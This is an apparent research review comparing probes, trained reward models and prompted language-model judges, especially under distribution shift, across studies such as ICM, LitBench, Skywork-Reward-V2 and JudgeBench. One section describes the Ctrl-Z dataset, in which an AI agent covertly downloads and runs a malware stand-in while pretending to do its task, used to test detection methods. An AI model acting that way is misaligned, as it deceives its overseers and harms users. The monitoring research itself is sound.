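*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes were more accurate than the models' written verdicts. The study covered instruction-tuned models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, and its tasks included comparing chatbot replies, rating summaries and choosing the sensible ending to a story.

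Their probes use pairs of prompts that show the model both options and end by stating that one is better, Choice 1 in one prompt and Choice 2 in the other. The researchers record the activations at the last token of each prompt, remove the average for that ending, and subtract one result from the other. They either fit a logistic classifier to these differences using labels or, without labels, take the direction along which the differences vary most. The unlabeled method is similar to CCS, which barely worked in GENIES, but it worked well here. The zero-shot baseline compares the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the options.

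Both probes beat this baseline almost everywhere. With 5,000 labelled examples, the supervised probe also beat LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes of the Gemma 2 models. But these tests drew the training and test examples from the same dataset, so they show that labels help when there is no distribution shift.

Maiya and colleagues then trained both kinds of probe on each of six datasets, using activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested each probe on the other five datasets. Across the 30 pairs of training and test datasets, the supervised probe had an average F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the unsupervised probe. The supervised probe scored higher in only five pairs. When the probes were trained on a task about the order of events and tested on summaries, the supervised probe scored 0.58 and the unsupervised one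 0.76.

Many of these scores are good, but they come without a row for the prompted judge, so they don't establish that a transferred probe beats zero-shot judgment. They do show that labels which helped on the source hurt on the target, much as in ProbeDrift. The unsupervised probe's score on each target was also nearly the same whatever the source, which suggests that it found a general direction already present in the instruction-tuned model. (A direction found this way has no sign, so a user still needs some way to learn which end means "better".)

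One experiment by Maiya and colleagues compared transferred probes with prompting. They trained the probes on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on its adversarial parts. Every method lost accuracy, but with the 70-billion-parameter Llama the probes lost much less than the prompted judge on all but one part. Smaller models gave broadly similar results. The experiment shows a real benefit from training under a shift, but a fairly narrow one, because the task and prompt stayed the same and the target was designed to mislead the prompted judge.

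### Small models as graders

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model's activations can replace a large model's grades. DeepSeek-V3 graded solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and fluency. The researchers trained probes on the activations of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict those grades, and compared the probes' predictions with the grades that the same small models wrote when prompted.

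Without a shift, the probes usually scored far higher than the prompted models. Some of that lead probably reflects the grader's own preferences, as with GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. The lead nearly disappeared when the prompted model was already good. On one quality, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.7% when prompted and 88.1% with a probe.

They also trained probes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on MATH, a harder set, then did the reverse. The figures below are F1 scores, averaged over the five qualities, for Qwen3-1.7B on the simpler task of separating grades of 4 and 5 from lower ones.

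| Test set | Prompted, no training | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 78% | 40% |
| MATH | 54% | 83% | 51% |

The transferred probe's average scores fell by 38 and 32 points and ended below the prompted model's, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the transferred scores as comparable to those without a shift. On individual qualities, the transferred probe still beat prompting in four of ten comparisons.

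Some of the loss may come from a badly placed cut-off. The data has equal numbers of each grade, so 40% of solutions count as good. A probe would score 45% if it labelled every solution bad and 23% if it labelled every solution good. On MATH, the transferred probe scored 45.0% for informativeness and 23.6% for fluency. In each case, it may have given nearly every solution the same label while still ranking good solutions above bad ones. PRR depends only on ranking, so a bad cut-off wouldn't affect it, and the drop here is not directly comparable with the drop in ProbeDrift.

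### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from tests without a shift. Probes did well in those tests in all three studies, although their margin over MSP was small in ProbeDrift. Cues peculiar to a benchmark can inflate a probe's lead in such tests. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained and tested probes within each of eight benchmarks and compared them with verdicts averaged over both response orders. The probes led by 7 points on average, with the largest leads on benchmarks where response length predicts the human label well. They trailed by 1 to 2 points on two benchmarks where length predicts almost nothing.

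Transfer results also differ because some shifts are milder than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH itself. On logic puzzles, the GSM8K probe scored 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on the puzzles. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studies probes that predict which verdicts will reverse when the order of the responses changes. It reports AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 for probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

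Neither of these transfer tests includes an untrained model's score for comparison, which is a common gap. Stacey and colleagues found 13 earlier papers that tested probes under distribution shift, and six of them had no strong untrained baseline.

When a study has a baseline, the type of baseline also matters. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts where a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions, with an AUROC of about 0.76. A simple predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty scored 0.73, which is statistically indistinguishable, while a zero-shot judge scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. ProbeDrift uses the harder baseline, output uncertainty, on short answers. The two studies of probes as judges use prompted verdicts, which are often weak in small models.

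Whether a probe beats the same baseline can depend on how hard the benchmark is. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate how likely a judge's verdict is to be right, and compared these estimates with the confidence the judge states in words. On JudgeBench, a hard benchmark outside the training data, the probe's estimates matched actual accuracy better for all six main judges. On RewardBench, which is easier, the stated confidence matched better for all six. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' overconfidence, which causes little error when most verdicts are correct, whereas training had made the probes' estimates conservative.

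## Datasets with misleading features, on which zero-shot judgment also fails

A trained method can match zero-shot judgment because both judge the same examples correctly, or because both follow the same misleading feature. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that help distinguish these cases. In each dataset, the examples also differ in a feature other than correctness, such as political leaning or a professor's endorsement. Most methods, including zero-shot prompting, tended to follow that feature.

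The models are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, and they give each verdict without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but no fine-tuned models, so their results are only indirect evidence about LoRA adapters and fine-tuned judges.

### What each method learns from

| Method | Data it uses |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Target examples with random labels |
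| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Target examples that the model labels itself, over several rounds |
| CCS and PCA probes | Unlabelled target examples |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Unlabelled target examples and the labelled number statements |
| Ensembles of probes | Unlabelled target examples, the labelled number statements or both |
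| Supervised ceilings | Labelled target examples, in a prompt or for a probe |

The PCA (principal component analysis) probe is the same kind of unsupervised probe that Maiya and colleagues used. The easy-to-hard probe is the clearest case of training on a source and testing on a target, because it is trained without any target data.

Canavan and colleagues made two choices that favour the probes over prompting. They used the correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's direction means "true", and they read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified GSM8K.

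Zero-shot prompting is barely better than chance on GSM8K. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge single solutions. Its accuracy was about 68% with sixteen correctly labelled examples in the prompt and about 61% with four randomly labelled examples. The random labels gave roughly 10 points more than no examples, which puts zero-shot accuracy near 51%, about 17 points below the correctly labelled prompt.

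### A professor's answer

For the first misleading feature, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. If the correct solution gives 5 and the other gives 4, for example, the user might say in the prompt that they aren't sure, but a professor said the answer is 4. The model then has to judge whether it is true or false that the first response is more correct. The professor endorses one of the two answers at random, so the endorsement doesn't help identify the right one.

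Most methods scored more than 10 points lower than on the same problems without a professor. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods' scores changed by less than 5 points. Rewriting one solution in the past or future tense changed most methods' scores by less than 2 points.

A 10-point loss in accuracy can result from a much larger change in behaviour. If a method scores 75% without the professor and then adopts the professor's answer on 40% of problems, it will be right on half of those, and its overall accuracy will fall to 65%. A method that always agreed with the professor would score 50%.

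Canavan and colleagues attribute the differences to salience, roughly how prominent a feature is in the model's processing. They suggest that the endorsement is more salient than punctuation or tense, so methods without target labels are more likely to pick it up. This is a hypothesis, because they infer salience from the same losses it is supposed to explain.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also gives a mathematical reason for CCS to fail here, proving that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency that CCS is trained to find. For example, suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" 0 whenever the professor agrees with the claim, and the reverse whenever the professor disagrees. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and neither is uncertain, so the probe's CCS loss is zero even though its output does not depend on the mathematics.

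This proof doesn't apply to zero-shot prompting, which has no such loss. A more likely reason it fails is that a pretrained model predicts what usually comes next, and text in which a professor gives an answer usually goes on to treat that answer as correct. An instruction-tuned judge that solved the problem before giving a verdict might be less influenced by the endorsement, but the experiment doesn't include one.

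### Political leaning and toxicity

The professor is an artificial addition, but the LIAR dataset has a misleading feature of its own. It contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated.

When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's verdicts matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better. Zero-shot prompting failed, and so did the easy-to-hard probe, even though its training labels marked only whether simple statements about numbers were true.

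The 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts followed politics. The model may not know whether many of the statements are true, but ignorance alone would lead to verdicts unrelated to either set of labels.

Canavan and colleagues found much the same on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the verdicts matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting succeeded here, but it had failed on LIAR, where the PCA ensembles succeeded. A developer without target labels would have had no good way to choose between the two methods.

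Two judges with the same accuracy on one of these datasets may or may not be making the same mistake. Suppose that two judges label every left-wing statement in LIAR as correct and every right-wing statement as incorrect. Both are right about half the time, and they agree on every statement. Two judges that guess independently are also right about half the time, but they agree on only about half the statements. A researcher can distinguish these cases by checking whether the judges agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In GENIES, for instance, the trained LoRA models agreed with the untrained perplexity rule more often than this.

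Without target labels, an overseer doesn't know how accurate a trained reward model or a prompted judge is, and could mistake their agreement for confirmation when both rely on the same misleading feature. Canavan and colleagues make a similar point about methods that use no labels, which can fail silently when used, for example, to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

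Training on labels doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on a misleading feature. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports that classifiers trained on correlated features usually generalize based on the stronger one, so a fine-tuned model could make the same mistake as a zero-shot judge if both started with the same strong feature.

### Malicious commands

Training on easy examples clearly helped in another test, which used the Ctrl-Z dataset. Ctrl-Z contains sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do an assigned task. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training data because real data would contain few attacks.

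With the 70-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard probe, trained only on which of two numbers is larger, reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe. Zero-shot prompting, which asks the model whether the commands look suspicious, doesn't use the training sequences, so its score was the same however many of them were safe, and at least 0.12 below the probe's.

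The advantage depended on model size. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

Ctrl-Z scores are harder to interpret because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore do better than chance by recognizing that model's commands. The blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also attributes the poor results of the unsupervised methods to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so sorting them by length does little to separate the two.

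### Confidence about political opinions

The last test mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}V_G}{\frac{1}{2}V_G + \frac{1}{2}V_P + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

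where $V_G$ and $\mu_G$ are the variance and mean of the scores on GSM8K, and $V_P$ and $\mu_P$ are those on the opinions.

If the means are equal and the variances are 4 and 1, relative confidence is 80%. It falls to 50% if both variances are 4, because the method then spreads its scores as widely on opinions as on mathematics. If the variances stay at 4 and 1 but the means differ by 4, it falls to 31%, because the method has mostly separated the two datasets instead of true from false.

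Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS separated mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A supervised probe trained to output 0.5 for opinions handled both kinds of example well, so the activations contained the information needed to separate them.

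Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with political opinion is an unrealistic shift, and this probably made CCS's mistake more likely. Bootstrapped prompting's mistake is harder to dismiss, because a reward model will often have to judge answers to questions that combine facts with values.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also start from pretrained models, but they fine-tune them. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label the target examples itself and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for a set of labels $D$ that maximizes

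$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

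For example, take two pairs of opposite claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four possible labellings. The labelling that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest, because a model with some concept of harmlessness can predict each of its labels from the others.

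There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the examples labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
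4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search.
5. Repeat, returning to old examples as well as new ones, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

When a change lowers the score by 5, the algorithm keeps it about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10 and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. The search can therefore escape from a bad set of labels early on, while the temperature is high.

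The third step matters because contradictions have little effect on the score. With the usual starting value of $\alpha = 50$, raising one label's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 to $U$, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two.

The results below are for Llama models with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and 70 billion on the other two tasks. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The last column uses the benchmarks' own labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca, each label comes from one human annotator.

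| Task | Zero-shot, pretrained | CCS probe | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels | Trained on dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

ICM scored 18 to 31 points higher than zero-shot prompting of the pretrained models. Wen and colleagues report that it also beat zero-shot prompting of chat models by a large margin on all three tasks. They take this as a sign of ICM's strength because developers heavily optimize chat models for popular benchmarks. But their shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, notes that, to their knowledge, the Llama chat model was not directly trained on these tasks.

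Neither comparison involves a distribution shift. ICM uses about 2,000 to 2,600 unlabelled examples from the target task, while the zero-shot models see none. The results show that a model's zero-shot judgments can be much worse than it is capable of, but they don't show that training on data from a different source would close the gap.

### How weak the baseline was

Much of ICM's lead over the pretrained models comes from those models' difficulty with the question format. On Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a single example with a random label brought a pretrained model within one point of its score with correctly labelled examples. A random label can't teach the model which responses are helpful, so the example probably helped by making the task and the expected answer clear.

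Across the tasks, prompting with randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labeled examples. Repeatedly reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A trained method that beats a pretrained model's zero-shot judgment may therefore have learned little more than which question it was supposed to answer.

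A trailing space in the original ICM prompts also contributed. Llama normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so when the prompt already ends in a space, the model is more likely to continue with a number than a word. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more.

The effect of the baseline is clearest on the task of identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% with correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, which reduces the possible gain from 15 points to 3. They suspect that differences between the prompts explain part of the discrepancy.

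They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop the algorithm.

Separately, ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is probably too high as an estimate of the model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as a ban on marking two different answers correct, but Shrivastava and colleagues say it groups answers by their true labels. For example, London and Saint Petersburg are both wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. Because the rule gives both answers the same label, a model that can identify London as a capital can label Saint Petersburg correctly without any knowledge of that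 city.

### Labels that fit the model's own concepts

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Prompts with ICM's labels always performed better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, training on them mostly strengthens a concept the model already has. That works well when the concept is the intended one, but on data like LIAR it could instead strengthen the model's concept of political leaning. Nobody appears to have tested ICM on that dataset.

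Correct labels can add information that the model's own labels lack. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to nearly chance. They didn't test ICM at that scale, so it may behave differently.

Wen and colleagues saw a related difference in reward models based on Claude. With 5,000 pairs of responses, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models had near-chance accuracy, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%.

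They built another dataset on which they expected ICM to fail. It assumes a user who likes poems about the sun, so the preferred poem in each pair is the one that contains the word "sun". The prompt asks only which poem is better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A zero-shot judge with the same prompt could not guess the preference either, though a few labelled pairs would probably teach it. On LIAR, by contrast, the prompt named the right concept but the model judged by a different one, and labelled examples from an easier task did not correct its verdicts.

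## Benchmarks on which trained reward models beat prompted judges

Trained reward models have some of their clearest wins on benchmarks of taste, and readers' tastes seem easier to learn from labels than to guess from a prompt. Prompted judges do better at deciding which of two difficult answers is correct and at comparing answers to legal questions.

Most of these benchmarks compare small trained models with much larger prompted ones. They mostly show which judge is more accurate, whereas experiments that prompt and train the same model show how much the training added.

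### Stories on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write short stories in response to prompts and upvote the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with more upvotes in each pair counts as the better one. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. The longer story originally won 65% of the time, so they dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

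The researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 and tested them on stories from 2023 onwards. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a linear output layer matched Reddit votes on 78% of pairs, as did a fine-tuned judge that answers with a letter. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 58%. The comparison seems fair to the prompted judges because the researchers wrote six prompts, some of which asked the judge to predict Reddit votes, and used the most accurate one for each model family.

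The shift here is mild, because the training and test stories come from the same forum. In a small follow-up, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance. The trained model kept its lead on AI-written stories, but 57% is low for a comparison between the best and worst of 64. The 57% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78%, which measures agreement with vote totals rather than with individual readers.

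### Writing without obvious errors

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wanted to know whether reward models recognize good writing when neither response has an obvious mistake. They built WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, in four steps:

1. Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts.
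2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.
3. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.
4. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

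Some objective cues probably remain. The preferred English responses vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones. In the Chinese pairs, the median score is 3 for preferred responses and 1 for rejected ones, and under the scoring guide, writing with flaws such as awkward word choice gets a 1.

The seven reward models averaged 58.2% and the 14 prompted judges 53.9%. In English, the best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8%, while the best judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%. In Chinese, the best reward model scored 73.3% and the best judge 62.7%.

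Nearly all of the reward models' lead comes from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other six average about 54.5%, and the four of them that output only a score average 52.7%, below the judges. The paper also appears to contain errors. Its discussion says the best bilingual reward model reaches only 62.5%, which doesn't match the scores of 73.3% and 81.8%. Two of the score-only models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying mistake.

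RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging taste may require this, but their other results don't support the idea well. Two more reward models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and prompted judges with stronger reasoning did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% in English. In LitBench, training judges on explanations from GPT-4.1 so that they would reason first lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%.

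Ying and colleagues also take large differences in a model's scores across genres as a sign that it relies on superficial rules. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But almost every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. Each pair would then be worth about 9 percentage points, and differences this large could easily be noise.

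None of the seven reward models was built for WritingPreferenceBench, so the benchmark may well be a distribution shift for them, but the paper doesn't examine how closely their training data resembles it. So far, the benchmark shows that one trained model did much better than the prompted judges and that general-purpose scalar models did not. LitBench is better evidence that training can teach a reward model a particular group's taste.

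### Forty million preference pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that poor data, not the scalar design, has limited reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and used those to train eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The first stage gathered just under a million pairs over eight rounds:

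1. Human annotators label some pairs, using search engines and language models to check facts and code.
2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the researchers test it on the human-labelled ones.
3. A search finds unlabelled pairs that resemble those the reward model found difficult. If it gives the human choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the search retrieves up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$, which is four for $p = 0.6$ and one for $p = 0.9$.
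4. Several language models vote on the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. Two reward models, one trained only on human-verified data, check the original labels. When the checks find a disagreement, language models can decide. An experimental version of the largest reward model also trains on the 14 million discarded pairs, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

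Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part over about nine months. After eight rounds with an early version of the data, reward models with human guidance averaged 83% on the benchmarks, and those without it averaged about 74%. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement. On human-labelled pairs with a fairly objective answer, language models alone agreed with the label 75% of the time, and 93% of the time when they also had human-labelled examples. On subjective pairs, the examples raised agreement from 63% to 84%.

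### Against the models that labelled the data

Liu and colleagues also had the language models that labelled their data judge the benchmarks by voting. The table compares this ensemble with their 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Trained on 26 million pairs | Trained on 40 million pairs | Ensemble of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, reasoning | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
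| RewardBench 2 | Harder questions, four responses each | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| RMB | Everyday tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors and distracting style | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers with a known solution | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions with a known solution | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
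| Average | | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The experimental version of the reward model beat the ensemble overall, 88.6 to 86.0, while the standard version only matched it. That is still a strong result for one small model that scores each response in a single pass, because the ensemble included models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Both versions beat the ensemble on the same five benchmarks and lost on the two that test only whether an answer is correct.

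Part of the reward model's advantage may come from the human annotators. The labelling models had human examples in their prompts, but Liu and colleagues don't mention giving the ensemble any for the benchmarks. If it had none, the reward model had learned indirectly from human judgments that the ensemble didn't have. This would matter most on subjective pairs, where the labelling models alone agreed least with people.

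RM-Bench shows that better training can overcome one kind of misleading feature, style. In its hard pairs, the wrong response has the more attractive style. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1% on these pairs, worse than guessing, while the experimental 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.5%.

The seven benchmarks are less clearly a large shift for Skywork. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check found no further copies. But training data can resemble a test without copying it. When they trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, the two models trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored best on PPE Preference, which also consists of Arena votes. Averaged over all the benchmarks, those two models scored about 62%, while the best model trained on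 a single dataset scored 69.4%.

### RewardBench 2

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished requests from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. On most of the 1,865 prompts, the model being tested has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. In the ranking published by Malik and colleagues, the standard Skywork reward model came first with 84.1%. The best general-purpose judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%.

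| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

Gemini leads only in mathematics, by 12 points. About two-thirds of Skywork's overall lead comes from Focus, where the bad responses answer a slightly altered version of the user's request. Ties contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

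A higher benchmark score doesn't always make a reward model more useful. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each question, and the quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the model being trained.

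### Working out the correct answer

Prompted judges' advantage in mathematics extends to other problems that they can work through. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Each of the 350 pairs contains a correct answer and an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, their style reveals little about which is correct.

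Prompted judges get no credit for verdicts that change with the order of the responses, so guessing would score 25%. A scalar model scores each response separately, so guessing would score 50%. This favours scalar models, but the best prompted judges still did well. The scores below come from Liu and colleagues. The Skywork model is the experimental version.

| Model | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Average |
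|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

The average gives each subject equal weight. Counting every pair equally instead puts Skywork slightly ahead of o3-mini, with 286 correct verdicts to 283. Results differed clearly by subject, with judges that reason at length doing best on logic and code. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average from 74.8% to 86.2%. GPT-4o scored low partly because Tan and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for it.

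The trained model did much better on knowledge questions, and it also beat Gemini on factuality in RewardBench 2. This is surprising because a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to know more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model may have seen similar questions in training, or learned to recognize signs of a wrong answer, such as hesitant wording. Neither benchmark tests these possibilities. Neither kind of judge is therefore better on all tasks with "checkable correctness". Reasoning helps when the judge can work out the answer from the question, but much less when it has to recall a fact.

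### Chinese law

Prompted judges clearly outperformed trained reward models on LegalRewardBench (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers law, a field that requires both specialised knowledge and reasoning. The benchmark has 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, ranging from recalling statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Either fixed rules or a proprietary language model scored the responses, using guides written by legal annotators. The annotators then checked every pair and kept only those on which they agreed with the automatic scores.

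Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%. The best fine-tuned judge scored 78.3%, and the best scalar model, a Skywork-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%. In a second check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with one another about 79% of the time when they could call a tie, so the leading judges may be close to the highest score these labels allow.

Huang and colleagues conclude that existing fine-tuned models transfer less reliably to law than general-purpose models. Size probably explains much of the gap, because most of the fine-tuned models have about 8 billion parameters. At that size, prompted Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%, slightly below the Skywork model built on it, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4%, below its Skywork version at 70.9%. General preference training therefore seems to have helped a little, even though Chinese law is a distribution shift for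 Skywork, whose training pairs are over 95% English.

The results also show that rankings can transfer poorly between benchmarks. Skywork's Llama model ranks first on RewardBench 2, but on Chinese law it scored 16 points below Claude Opus 4.7 and 7 points below Skywork's own Qwen model. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which did so well on WritingPreferenceBench, scored 68.2% here (listed under a slightly different name), only 2.4 points above the prompted model it was trained from.

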